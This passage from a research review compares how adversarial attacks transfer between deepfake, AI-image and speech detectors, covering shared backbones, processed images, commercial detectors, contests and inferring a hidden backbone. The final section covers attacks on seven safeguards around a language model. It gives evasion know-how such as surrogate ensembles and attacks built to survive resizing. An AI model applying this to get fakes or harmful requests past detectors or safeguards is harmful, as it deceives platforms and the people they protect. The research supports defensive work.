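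Fine-tuned models inherit some of these problems. Developers had made 419 models from the flagged ones, and the scanner had flagged 43 of them. The true number may be higher, because the scanner had not checked every derivative. Most of the 24 derivatives of one widely used text classifier had no scan result, and only four had moved to a safer file format.

Nguyen and colleagues extracted the recurring patterns in code that used flagged models. In these patterns, developers never verified where a model came from or whether someone had altered it before they loaded it. A builder who loads a detector's backbone in the same way would have no warning that it was a tampered copy with a planted weakness.

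## Experiments that compare shared and different backbones

Whether a shared backbone is a single point of failure depends on how detectors with other backbones respond to the same altered images. Musso and colleagues tested this with three backbones, and two other experiments covered many more pairs of detectors.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues built 60 deepfake detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three designs were convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Half of the detectors started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the other half from networks pretrained to recognise faces. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake: swapped faces, reanimated faces, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces. The fifth contained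 all four kinds. All the weights of every detector were updated in training, a setting that Musso and colleagues had left to future work.

Each of the 60 detectors in turn was the surrogate used to alter the same 2,000 fakes, and the other 59 were the targets. This gives 3,540 ordered pairs for each of two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, while CW-EOT searches for a change that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisy. Both attacks fooled the surrogate on more than 99% of images on average, so an attack that failed on a target had usually still fooled the surrogate.

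Simple averages could mislead here, because pairs that share one property may differ from other pairs in further ways. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that were alike in everything except the property of interest. For example, take all pairs in which the surrogate was pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, while the target was pretrained on face recognition and trained on reanimated faces. There are 36 such pairs. In six of them, both detectors have the same network design, and in the other 30 they do not. Subtracting the average success rate of the 30 from that of the six gives the effect of a shared design for this combination. The published figure is the average over all 90 combinations that allow the comparison. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

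| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone (the same network design) | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Fakes used for training | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Type of network only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The main pattern also held when they left out any one network design or training set.

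The shared property that matters most differs between the two attacks. Mamede and colleagues suggest that each attack exploits a different kind of similarity between detectors, but they did not measure gradients or features to check this. The attacks may differ because a change that has to survive rotation and noise must rely on broad patterns, which different networks can learn from the same data. AutoAttack's changes don't have to survive rotation and noise, so they may rely more on details specific to one network design.

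The first row of the table may understate the risk of building on the same public model, because it treats two detectors as sharing a backbone if they have the same design, even when their pretraining differs. In 50 of the 90 comparisons the pretraining did differ. For example, one Swin-T detector was pretrained on ImageNet and the other on faces, so they started from different weights. Two detectors built on the same downloaded model share both design and pretraining.

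The published averages allow a rough estimate for that case. Under AutoAttack, pairs with different pretraining had an average success rate of 2% to 3%. One in six of these pairs shared a design, so the rate for those pairs could have been at most about 18%, even if they accounted for every success. The overall effect was 22.3 points, so a shared design must have added at least 28 points where the pretraining was also the same.

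The effect of pretraining, by contrast, comes mostly from comparisons between detectors with different designs, which make up 750 of the 870 comparisons behind that row. Networks pretrained on ImageNet thus shared weaknesses even when their designs differed, and full fine-tuning did not remove those weaknesses. A builder who replaces one ImageNet network with another may therefore keep part of the risk.

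### One surrogate or the best of many

Attacks transferred 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, averaged over all surrogates and targets, so an attacker who picks one surrogate at random will usually fail. But these averages include many surrogates that had little in common with the target.

Mamede and colleagues also measured how often fakes got past a target when the attacker could use the best surrogate for each image. With all 59 other detectors available, the average success rate was 91.9% under AutoAttack and 90.0% under CW-EOT. When they excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or had trained on all of the target's training fakes, the rate fell to 29.7% under AutoAttack and 62.6% under CW-EOT. It was 64.5% if the attacker could use either attack.

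The 64.5% figure is far above the low averages partly because an attack needed only one success among many tries. In the strict test, each target still had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, which with two attacks made 60 to 80 altered versions of each fake. If an attacker had 30 independent tries with a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The real tries were not independent, but having many of them still raised the chance that at least one would succeed.

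The 64.5% figure is an upper bound for an attacker limited to these surrogates and attacks. To reach it, the attacker would have to know which version of each fake would pass, or submit the versions one after another and see the detector's verdicts, though a platform might notice dozens of nearly identical uploads. An attacker with more surrogates or a better attack could exceed 64.5%.

The strict attacker also kept some advantages. Surrogates could have the same kind of pretraining as the target, and all 60 detectors were trained on the same real images. If the target was trained on all four kinds of fake, the attacker could still use surrogates trained on any one of them. But the strict rules also reduced the number of surrogates, so the fall in success is not entirely due to the surrogates being less similar to the target.

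Each of the 60 detectors comes from a single training run, so the study does not measure how much results would vary if training were repeated. The detectors were also only moderately accurate. Those trained on one kind of fake had an average AUROC of 0.93 on that kind, but the average for all 60 was 0.75 on a mixture of fakes and 0.63 on a different dataset. The attacked images came equally from all four kinds of fake, so many detectors were tested mostly on kinds they were not trained on. They may have classified some of these images as fake by only a small margin, which would make the attack easier. None of the detectors was built on CLIP or DINO.

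### CLIP detectors and convolutional detectors

In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison that included CLIP. They trained four convolutional detectors and four CLIP-based ones on the same dataset, so differences in training images could not explain the results. White-box attacks tailored to each image succeeded every time. Attacks built against one group and used on the other succeeded less than 46% of the time at the smaller of two attack strengths and less than 64% at the larger.

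CLIP and convolutional detectors appear to rely on different patterns in the image. Attacks mostly changed coarser patterns when aimed at CLIP detectors and finer ones when aimed at convolutional detectors. De Rosa and colleagues also blurred images to remove fine detail and found that a CLIP detector needed less fine detail than a convolutional detector did. This difference gives a reason why an attack on one type may not fool the other.

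Results within each group were mixed. Attacks transferred very well among three of the convolutional detectors, one with a ConvNeXt backbone and two with a modified ResNet-50, but did not transfer from these three to a detector with an ordinary ResNet-50. The first layer in each of the three kept the image at full resolution, while the first layer in the ordinary ResNet-50 shrank it. A small change to a backbone's design can therefore affect transfer more than whether the backbone is a ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt.

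The benchmark *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images, most of them from different research groups. Three use CLIP: the linear head of Ojha and colleagues, a detector by Koutlis and Papadopoulos that also reads CLIP's intermediate layers, and one by Chen and colleagues. Two, by Wang and colleagues and by Corvi and colleagues, are based on ResNet-50. The other two are a ConvNeXt version of Chen and colleagues' detector and a detector by Cavia and colleagues that examines tiny patches of the image separately.

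Success in this study is the percentage of a detector's AUROC that the attack removes. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.45, success is 50%. A fall to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, would count as only 44%. The attacker alters real photographs to look fake as well as fakes to look real. These figures therefore cannot be compared directly with those of Mamede and colleagues, who counted fakes that went undetected.

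Each row of the table shows the detector used to make the attack, and each column shows the target. The budget is 16/255, twice the usual one.

| Attack made on | CLIP (Ojha) | CLIP (Koutlis) | CLIP (Chen) | ResNet (Wang) | ResNet (Corvi) | ConvNeXt (Chen) | Patches (Cavia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Ojha) | 100.0% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 21.6% | 28.6% |
| CLIP (Koutlis) | 77.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 52.4% | 31.8% |
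| CLIP (Chen) | 91.6% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| ResNet (Wang) | 7.3% | 35.2% | 2.2% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| ResNet (Corvi) | 9.9% | 41.4% | 7.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| ConvNeXt (Chen) | 3.4% | 26.9% | 17.0% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 96.9% | 34.5% |
| Patches (Cavia) | 4.3% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 100.0% |
| All six except the target | 86.5% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 73.5% | 87.0% | 78.2% | 54.7% |

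An attack made on one CLIP detector reduced the AUROC of the other two CLIP detectors by at least 77.6%, but reduced that of the two ResNet detectors by no more than 5.5%. Attacks transferred just as well between the two ResNet detectors as between the CLIP detectors.

Shared training images do not explain this pattern. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the detectors, including Ojha's and both ResNets, on the same dataset, yet attacks between Ojha's detector and the two ResNets still succeeded less than 10% of the time in both directions. The other two CLIP detectors were trained on different images, but attacks crafted against them defeated Ojha's detector. For this attack, sharing CLIP mattered far more than sharing training images. This fits the AutoAttack results of Mamede and colleagues, in which shared training fakes added only 3.2 points. An attack like CW-EOT might give a different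 result.

In the table, attacks sometimes transferred between types of network and sometimes failed to transfer within one type. Attacks made on CLIP detectors removed 21.6% to 52.4% of the ConvNeXt detector's AUROC, while attacks made on the ConvNeXt detector hardly affected the two ResNets, which are also convolutional. CLIP and ResNet-50 differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison cannot establish which of these differences protects one group from attacks on the other.

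The changes are visible in many of this study's altered images. Their average score on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. But the pattern holds even at 8/255, where attacks between CLIP detectors had success rates of at least 73.3%, while attacks from CLIP detectors on the two ResNets reached at most 4.4%.

### One image against several detectors

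An attacker who does not know the target's backbone can alter an image to fool several surrogates at once. This is more practical than choosing the best of many versions, because the attacker submits only one image and needs no feedback. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six detectors together and tested the seventh, success ranged from 54.7% to 97.6% (last row of the table). Random noise within the same perturbation limit reduced AUROC by less than 16% on average, so the attack did more than degrade the images.

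These figures probably overstate the danger to a detector with an unusual backbone. When one CLIP detector was the target, the attacker could still use the other two as surrogates, and each ResNet detector also had a closely related detector among the surrogates. The patch-based detector, which had no close match, lost the least. For six of the seven targets, the best single surrogate did more damage than the combined attack, but an attacker using the combined attack does not need to know which surrogate is best.

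Eddoubi and colleagues then attacked all seven detectors together and tested the resulting images on nine others. They built four of the nine by training linear heads on two versions of DINOv2, a small transformer called ViT-Tiny, and CoDE, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Other groups had made the remaining five. The table gives the results for a budget of 16/255. Its last column, recalculated from the rounded AUROC values, shows how much of each detector's advantage over guessing the attack removed.

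| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Share of AUROC lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% | 34% |
| DINOv2 variant, linear head | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% | 29% |
| ViT-Tiny, linear head | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% | 38% |
| CoDE, linear head | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% | 62% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% | 70% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% | 64% |
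| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% | 56% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% | over 100% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% | over 100% |

The DINOv2 detectors lost the least, which agrees with Musso and colleagues' finding that attacks made on CLIP or Swin rarely fooled a DINOv2 detector. But ViT-Tiny did almost as well, so the resistance may come less from DINOv2 itself than from differences from the seven attacked detectors. All four linear heads were trained on the dataset used to retrain four of those seven, which is further evidence that shared training images contributed little to this attack.

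Effort is an apparent exception to the pattern, but it is not good evidence that a detector can share CLIP safely. It adapts part of CLIP and lost only 20% of its AUROC, but that took it from 0.70 to 0.56, where guessing would score 0.50. It therefore lost most of its limited ability to detect these fakes.

Eddoubi and colleagues do not name the backbones of the five outside detectors. Their results therefore do not establish whether OmniAID and DDA fell furthest because they had a backbone in common with the attacked detectors. DDA had the highest AUROC of the nine before the attack, so good performance on ordinary images was no guide to robustness. (The next section covers the same study's small test of commercial detectors.)

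### Attacks on general-purpose backbones

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared 18 backbones on ordinary image tasks. The backbones included several sizes of DINOv2 and models from other projects that also learned from unlabelled images. They trained heads for each backbone to classify images and to label every pixel. The attacker altered an image to change the backbone's features as much as possible, without using the head.

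Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks made on one backbone rarely worked on another, with no clear pattern in the exceptions. Attacks were more likely to transfer between different sizes of a model with the same kind of pretraining, but not consistently. A detector built on DINOv2 Large may therefore gain some protection if the attacker has only DINOv2 Small, though its builder could not rely on that protection.

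Attacks seldom transferred between the models that Pulfer and colleagues tested, although all except DINOv2 had been pretrained on ImageNet. This seems to conflict with the large effect of shared pretraining among the 60 deepfake detectors. However, the models in Pulfer and colleagues' study had learned from images in various ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or matching different views of it, whereas the ImageNet networks of Mamede and colleagues shared a kind of pretraining and were then all trained to detect deepfakes. The attacks also differed, and those of Pulfer and colleagues made rather small changes, typically about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale for pixel values. Both results are compatible with the idea that models share weaknesses when they learn similar tasks from similar images, but neither study tested this directly.

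Pulfer and colleagues also measured whether attacks made on a public backbone still work after someone fine-tunes it. They fine-tuned three backbones to classify ImageNet photographs, either fully or with LoRA. The table shows accuracy on attacked images, so a low figure means that the attack worked:

| Backbone | Only a new head | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
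| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks. This matters for detectors such as ShallowReal, which won the NTIRE deepfake contest and was built by adapting DINOv3 with LoRA. An attacker might need only the public DINOv3 to fool ShallowReal, although nobody has shown this for that detector.

How well full fine-tuning protects a detector may depend on how the attacker works. The backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues also worked on fully fine-tuned classifiers, though the two studies are hard to compare because theirs used mostly convolutional networks and defined success differently. In the experiment on 60 detectors, every target was fully fine-tuned, but the attacker's surrogates had also been trained to detect deepfakes. A builder who fine-tunes the whole backbone may thus be fairly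 safe from an attacker who has only the public model, but less safe from one who also trains a detector.

### Detectors that share a method

Detectors can also fail together because they use the same method. Some detectors of AI-generated images use the autoencoder from an image generator such as Stable Diffusion instead of a trained classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The generator's own images tend to change little when rebuilt, while real photographs change more, so the detector labels an image fake if the rebuilt version is close to the original.

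Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three reconstruction-based detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. They altered fake images so that an autoencoder would reconstruct them badly, without tailoring the changes to any one detector. The same altered images defeated all three. With changes limited to 3/255 or 4/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255, AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or less.

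The attack also worked when the attacker and the detector used autoencoders from different generators. Replacing the autoencoder would therefore not remove the weakness, because the attack exploits the detectors' shared assumption that fakes are easy to rebuild. All three detectors also measured the difference between images with LPIPS, a similarity measure that relies on a neural network, and the stronger attack targeted LPIPS directly. When Demchenko and colleagues made the attack with a simpler measure of difference, it became considerably weaker, though it still worked in most cases.

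The experiment used only 300 fakes and 100 real photographs, and mostly relied on one of RDD's two scores. The other score, which measures how well the generator can remove noise from the compressed image, distinguished fakes better as the attack grew stronger. Adding it made RDD more robust, especially against the weaker attack. A second source of evidence can therefore help if the attack does not disturb it in the same way.

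*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied AEROBLADE and two detectors that apply a trained classifier to measurements of how well a diffusion model rebuilds or denoises an image. The researchers trained or calibrated versions for four generators. When they built an attack on one detector and used it against a detector with a different method, the second detector's average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the test images were real.

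Jiang and colleagues explain that the targets tended to put every altered image in the same class. If that class is "real", all the fakes pass; if it is "fake", none do, but the detector also rejects every altered photograph. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so that figure doesn't show how many fakes got through. The result is good evidence that these methods break down under the same disturbance, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reliably pass fakes off as real.

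### Speech detectors

The closest comparison for speech found almost no extra harm from a shared backbone. *Spoofing Attacker Also Benefits from Self-Supervised Pretrained Model* (Ito and Horiguchi, 2023) built detectors on four public speech models and fully fine-tuned them. The attacker trained a converter to alter synthetic speech until a surrogate, built on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, could hardly distinguish the altered speech's features from the real speaker's.

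They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for speech sent over telephone connections:

| Detector's backbone | No attack | Attack made with wav2vec 2.0 | Attack made with HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.2% | 16.6% | 16.5% |
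| HuBERT | 4.9% | 25.9% | 24.0% |
| WavLM | 8.0% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| WavLM+ | 7.6% | 26.9% | 25.7% |

The detector built on wav2vec 2.0 did about equally badly against both attacks, and the HuBERT detector did slightly better against the attack made with its own backbone. The two WavLM detectors never shared a backbone with the attacker, but their error rates rose at least as much as the wav2vec 2.0 detector's. Ito and Horiguchi conclude that builders can reasonably use public speech models.

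That conclusion may be too reassuring for other kinds of attack. The converter had no limit on how much it could change the audio, and the examples that Ito and Horiguchi show rarely kept the harmonic structure of the original speech. Such large changes might confuse many detectors, whatever their backbone. The attack also raised the error rate of an older detector without a pretrained backbone from 18.1% to more than 60%. In addition, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the basic WavLM had all learned from the same recordings, so even the detectors with different backbones were not fully independent. An experiment with frozen backbones and small changes to the audio could give a different result.

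Two newer audio studies address parts of this question. *MixedTruth* (2026) tested a detector that combines several kinds of evidence, including separate analyses of the voice and the background sound. The attacker had a WavLM surrogate trained on the same data as the detector. At the same budget, white-box attacks succeeded nearly every time, but for two of the detector's classes, only 0.9% of the attacks made on the surrogate produced the verdict the attacker wanted. In those cases, knowing the training data helped little without a surrogate that used similar evidence.

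*FoeGlass* (2026) searches for synthetic speech that a detector already misses, instead of altering a recording. In almost all cases, speech found by searching against one detector fooled the others more often than speech produced without a search. Detectors trained on speech from a particular generator were relatively robust to that generator's output. Some of the shared failures therefore probably came from gaps in the training data, which switching backbones would not fix.

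## Tests on commercial detectors and images shared online

In most of the experiments so far, the altered image reached the detector exactly as the attacker had made it. Social media platforms usually compress and resize what people upload, and an attacker may not know which detector a platform uses. Both could make attacks less effective than in the laboratory.

### Compressed and resized images

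Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors under these conditions in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, first released as *Fake It Until You Break It*. The four detectors, which RAID also covers, are Ojha and colleagues' linear head on CLIP, Chen and colleagues' CLIP and ConvNeXt detectors, and Corvi and colleagues' ResNet detector. In this study, all four were trained on the same images. The test set contained 750 real and 750 generated images.

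In the main attacks, the attacker could not look inside the target but had one or all of the other three detectors as surrogates. The attacker altered fakes to look real and photographs to look fake, within the usual budget of 8/255. Mavali and colleagues then imitated the processing on social media. Their medium level shrinks an image to 75% of its size and compresses it. Their heavy level halves the size, compresses much more strongly, and adds blur and noise. The table gives the average AUROC of the four detectors:

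| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| One surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Three surrogates | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing during the attack | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| No surrogate, up to 500 queries to the target | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

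(The paper prints two conflicting sets of averages for some of these attacks. The table uses the set that agrees with the paper's text.)

Processing the images weakened most attacks, but attacks prepared for it remained nearly as effective at the medium level, which is the closest to ordinary social media. The strongest attack cut the accuracy of the linear head on CLIP from 80.9% to 3.1%. Accuracy recovered to 19.4% after medium processing and to 50.3% after heavy processing, about the 50% expected from guessing.

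The study also shows how processing affects the advantage of sharing a backbone. The next table gives the AUROC of the same CLIP detector when the attacker used a single surrogate and made no allowance for processing:

| Surrogate | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' CLIP detector | 0.180 | 0.615 | 0.640 |
| Chen and colleagues' ConvNeXt detector | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.683 |
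| Corvi and colleagues' ResNet detector | 0.775 | 0.818 | 0.703 |

Without processing, the surrogate that shared CLIP was far more damaging than the other two. Medium processing removed about two thirds of that advantage, and heavy processing nearly all of it. Mavali and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the attack that uses random resizing, so a better-prepared attacker might keep more of the advantage.

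A different backbone gave little protection against the strongest attack. Corvi and colleagues' detector was the only one of the four built on a ResNet, and its AUROC stayed above 0.6 whichever single surrogate the attacker used. When the attacker used three surrogates and random resizing, the AUROC fell to 0.06. However, the surrogates were trained on the same images as the target, which probably helped the attacker.

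The attacks in the RAID benchmark were not designed to withstand image processing, and ordinary JPEG compression weakened them considerably. At a budget of 8/255, Eddoubi and colleagues found that their combined attack reduced the AUROC of Ojha and colleagues' detector by 75.3% without compression but only 21.4% with it. For Corvi and colleagues' detector, compression reduced the loss only from 73.4% to 55.2%. Compression protected the CLIP detectors more than the ResNet ones, perhaps because it erases fine detail that CLIP detectors rely on less. Demchenko and colleagues saw a smaller benefit for reconstruction-based detectors. Light compression slightly improved their results on altered images, but stronger compression did more harm than good.

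### Commercial detectors

Mavali and colleagues also tested HIVE, a commercial detector, through its free web page. They altered images using all four research detectors as surrogates. The page's usage limits restricted the test to 200 images.

HIVE's AUROC was 0.989 on unaltered images, 0.868 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255. Its accuracy at the company's recommended threshold fell from 95.5% to 79.5% and then 70.4%. HIVE resisted the attack much better than the research detectors, but at the larger budget it still misjudged about 30% of images, which is too many for a platform to rely on it. The company confirmed that the results were valid.

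Part of the damage was that HIVE recognised fewer real photographs, which would not help someone pass off a fake. On the harder of the two image collections, the share of photographs it recognised as real fell from 82% at the smaller budget to 69.4% at the larger one, while the share of fakes it caught rose from 72% to 82%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that HIVE treats strong alterations as traces of AI generation. An attacker could exploit such false alarms to discredit genuine photographs.

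Eddoubi and colleagues submitted RAID images to two commercial detectors, HIVE and Sightengine. They used 50 photographs and 50 fakes, with each fake in both its original and altered form. They did not state the perturbation budget.

| Detector | Photographs recognised as real | Original fakes caught | Altered fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| HIVE | 100% | 60% | 44% |

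Sightengine went from catching 33 of the 50 fakes to catching none. HIVE's results differed by only eight images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. HIVE also missed 40% of the unaltered fakes, although it had separated fakes from photographs almost perfectly in the other study. RAID's images are small crops, compressed to match ordinary photographs, which may explain why HIVE did worse on them.

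These results confirm that attacks built on public detectors can affect commercial ones, but not that a shared backbone is the reason. Neither study identifies the backbone of HIVE or Sightengine, and the attacks used several kinds of surrogates.

### A contest with hidden detectors

AADD-2025, a contest at the conference ACM Multimedia, tested attacks on detectors the attackers had never seen. Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* that 13 teams each altered 1,403 AI-generated images to make them pass as real. The organisers at IPLAB, a laboratory at the University of Catania, released two of the four detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and used the other two only for the final evaluation. The hidden detectors were a transformer (ViT-B/16) and a DenseNet-121 that analyses an image's frequencies instead of its colours.

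For each detector it fooled, an altered image earned points equal to its structural similarity to the original, which is at most 1. With four detectors and 1,403 images, the highest possible score was 5,612. A team could approach 2,806 points by fooling only the two detectors it already had. The winning score was 2,740, so the ranking does not measure how well an attack transferred to the other two.

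In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe their second-placed entry, which fooled the released detectors with 99.9% of images, but the hidden transformer with only 1.5% and the frequency detector with 9.7%. In *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) describe their third-placed entry, which had success rates of about 98% on the released detectors. It fooled the hidden transformer with 45 of the 1,403 images and the frequency detector with 54.

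Both teams included a surrogate with the same ViT-B/16 design as the hidden transformer. Seo and colleagues used a public model that recognised only about 70% of the contest's fakes. When they removed it after the contest, success against the hidden transformer rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. They conclude that a surrogate needs to behave like the target, not just share its architecture. Göller and colleagues trained their own transformer, but the hidden one was also trained on an additional collection of real faces. Neither paper establishes whether the surrogate and the target started from the same pretrained weights, so these results don't measure the risk of sharing a downloaded backbone.

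The winners probably achieved much better transfer, but with more visible changes. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) altered images inside a diffusion model instead of changing pixels directly. They report 100% transfer, but only from one released detector to the other. Battiato and colleagues give a similarity range of 0.74 to 0.93 for the top three entries. The second and third averaged about 0.92 and 0.93, so the winner's similarity must be 0.74. At that similarity, 2,740 points mean the winner fooled about 2.6 of the four detectors per image. If it fooled both released detectors every time, it fooled the hidden ones in roughly a third of the tests.

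Later attacks appear to transfer better. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to plan attacks on the same images and report a substantial gain over earlier methods against transformers that the attacker never queried. In the 2026 contest, described in IPLAB's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the organisers compressed and processed the altered images before scoring them. Teams again had two detectors and altered 1,600 fakes. The winner scored 5,562 points and third place scored 2,846. If a success again earned at most one point, the two released detectors could account for at most 3,200 of the winner's points. The contest page mentions both six and eight detectors, but on either count the winner must have fooled hidden detectors in at least about a quarter of the tests.

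### Predicting which image will pass

Success rates like these are averages over many images, and Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that such averages exaggerate the danger. They say an attacker who knows nothing about the target's internals has practically no way to predict whether a particular altered image will fool it. They therefore doubt that transfer is useful to attackers for whom a failed attempt would have serious consequences.

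How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. The second-placed AADD entry got an average of 5.6% of its altered images past the hidden detectors. At that rate, a spammer who posts 1,000 fakes would get about 56 through and wouldn't need to know in advance which ones. Someone who needs one particular image to pass an identity check, and who loses the account after a failure, would have a 5.6% chance of success.

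Repeated attempts improve those odds, but perhaps by less than a simple calculation suggests. If each new version of an image had an independent 5.6% chance of passing, at least one of 12 versions would pass about 50% of the time. But some images may be much harder to disguise than others. If half of them could never pass and the rest had an 11.2% chance per version, the average would still be 5.6%, but at least one of 12 versions would pass for only about 38% of images.

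An attacker who sees the target's verdicts on several versions of an image does not have to predict which will pass and can keep one that does. Such an attacker could reach the best-case success rates in the experiment with 60 deepfake detectors. A free public page such as HIVE's lets people check an image before they use it elsewhere, although limits on use slow them down. Feedback is much less useful without good surrogates. In the tests by Mavali and colleagues, attacks with up to 500 queries per image did less damage than a single surrogate did on average, which they attribute partly to the limited number of queries.

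Katzir and Elovici's argument is weakest when the attacker has the target's backbone. When the attacker also had a small sample of the detector's training data, Musso and colleagues' attacks on frozen CLIP worked so reliably that an attacker could be fairly confident of success on any one image.

### Keeping the backbone secret

Secrecy could therefore help by forcing the attacker to guess. The low transfer rates of the second and third AADD entries are consistent with this, although the hidden detectors also differed from the released ones in other ways. RAID's comparison of single surrogates also suggests this, since a surrogate usually worked well only against detectors of a related type.

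An attacker does not always need to know which backbone a detector uses. Most of the leading deepfake detectors at NTIRE used models from the DINO or CLIP family, so an attacker could build surrogates on both and attack them together. Keeping the backbone secret protects a detector better if the backbone is unusual, but then much of the protection comes from the choice of backbone.

A detector's answers can also reveal its backbone. If a frozen backbone turns two images into nearly the same features, any linear head on it will give them nearly the same score. Research on identifying a model's pretrained source uses such regularities, comparing the model's answers with those expected from each candidate backbone. Fine-tuning makes the match less exact, and a service that returns only "real" or "fake" provides less to compare than one that returns a precise score. The success rates of attacks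 can also help identify the backbone. If images altered using CLIP pass much more often than images altered using a ResNet, the target probably uses CLIP or something close to it.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. A platform that buys a second detector as a backup cannot tell whether the two share a backbone unless the vendors disclose what they use. A vendor could reduce this problem by telling customers in confidence.

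### Evidence of real misuse

None of these studies documents anyone outside research using an adversarial example to get a fake past a deployed detector. Mavali and colleagues cite an FBI figure of nearly $893 million in losses reported in AI-related complaints in 2025. That figure covers scams that use AI, such as cloned voices and forged documents, whether or not anyone altered the material to fool a detector.

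The closest example is an image of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine rated it fake with 70% confidence. After Eddoubi and colleagues altered it using Corvi and colleagues' detector as the surrogate, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence. The researchers altered the image after the event, so the version people had spread was the original.

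These studies found no such attacks, but that is only weak evidence that they don't happen. When an attack succeeds, the detector doesn't flag the image, and an investigator who later identified it as fake might blame ordinary detector error. Platforms could look for attacks more easily, because they hold the original uploads and can see when one account submits many nearly identical images.

The tests also leave out much of what happens on a real platform. Mavali and colleagues simulated the processing because platforms' terms of service restrict such experiments. A platform may also check an account's history, look for known copies of an image or ask a person to review it, and a change that fools the detector might not affect those checks. But many people who spread fakes may not need an adversarial attack. Heavy processing alone made the four research detectors much worse at telling fakes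 from photographs, and anyone can compress an image or add noise.

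## Shared failures among language-model safeguards

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. As with pairs of image detectors, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody before them had measured this for any pair of safeguards.

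### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak built-in resistance to harmful requests. They used 100 harmful requests from a public test set to attack each safeguard separately, and repeated the experiment three times. An attack counted as successful if an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded.

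| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable under the protected model | 72% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Measures how unusual the text is, without a model | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Linear head on the protected model's middle-layer features | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | The same, on features from an early layer | 75% |
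| Refusal prompt | Standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on several garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% |
| Guard model | Separate classifier that checks the prompt and the answer | 3% |

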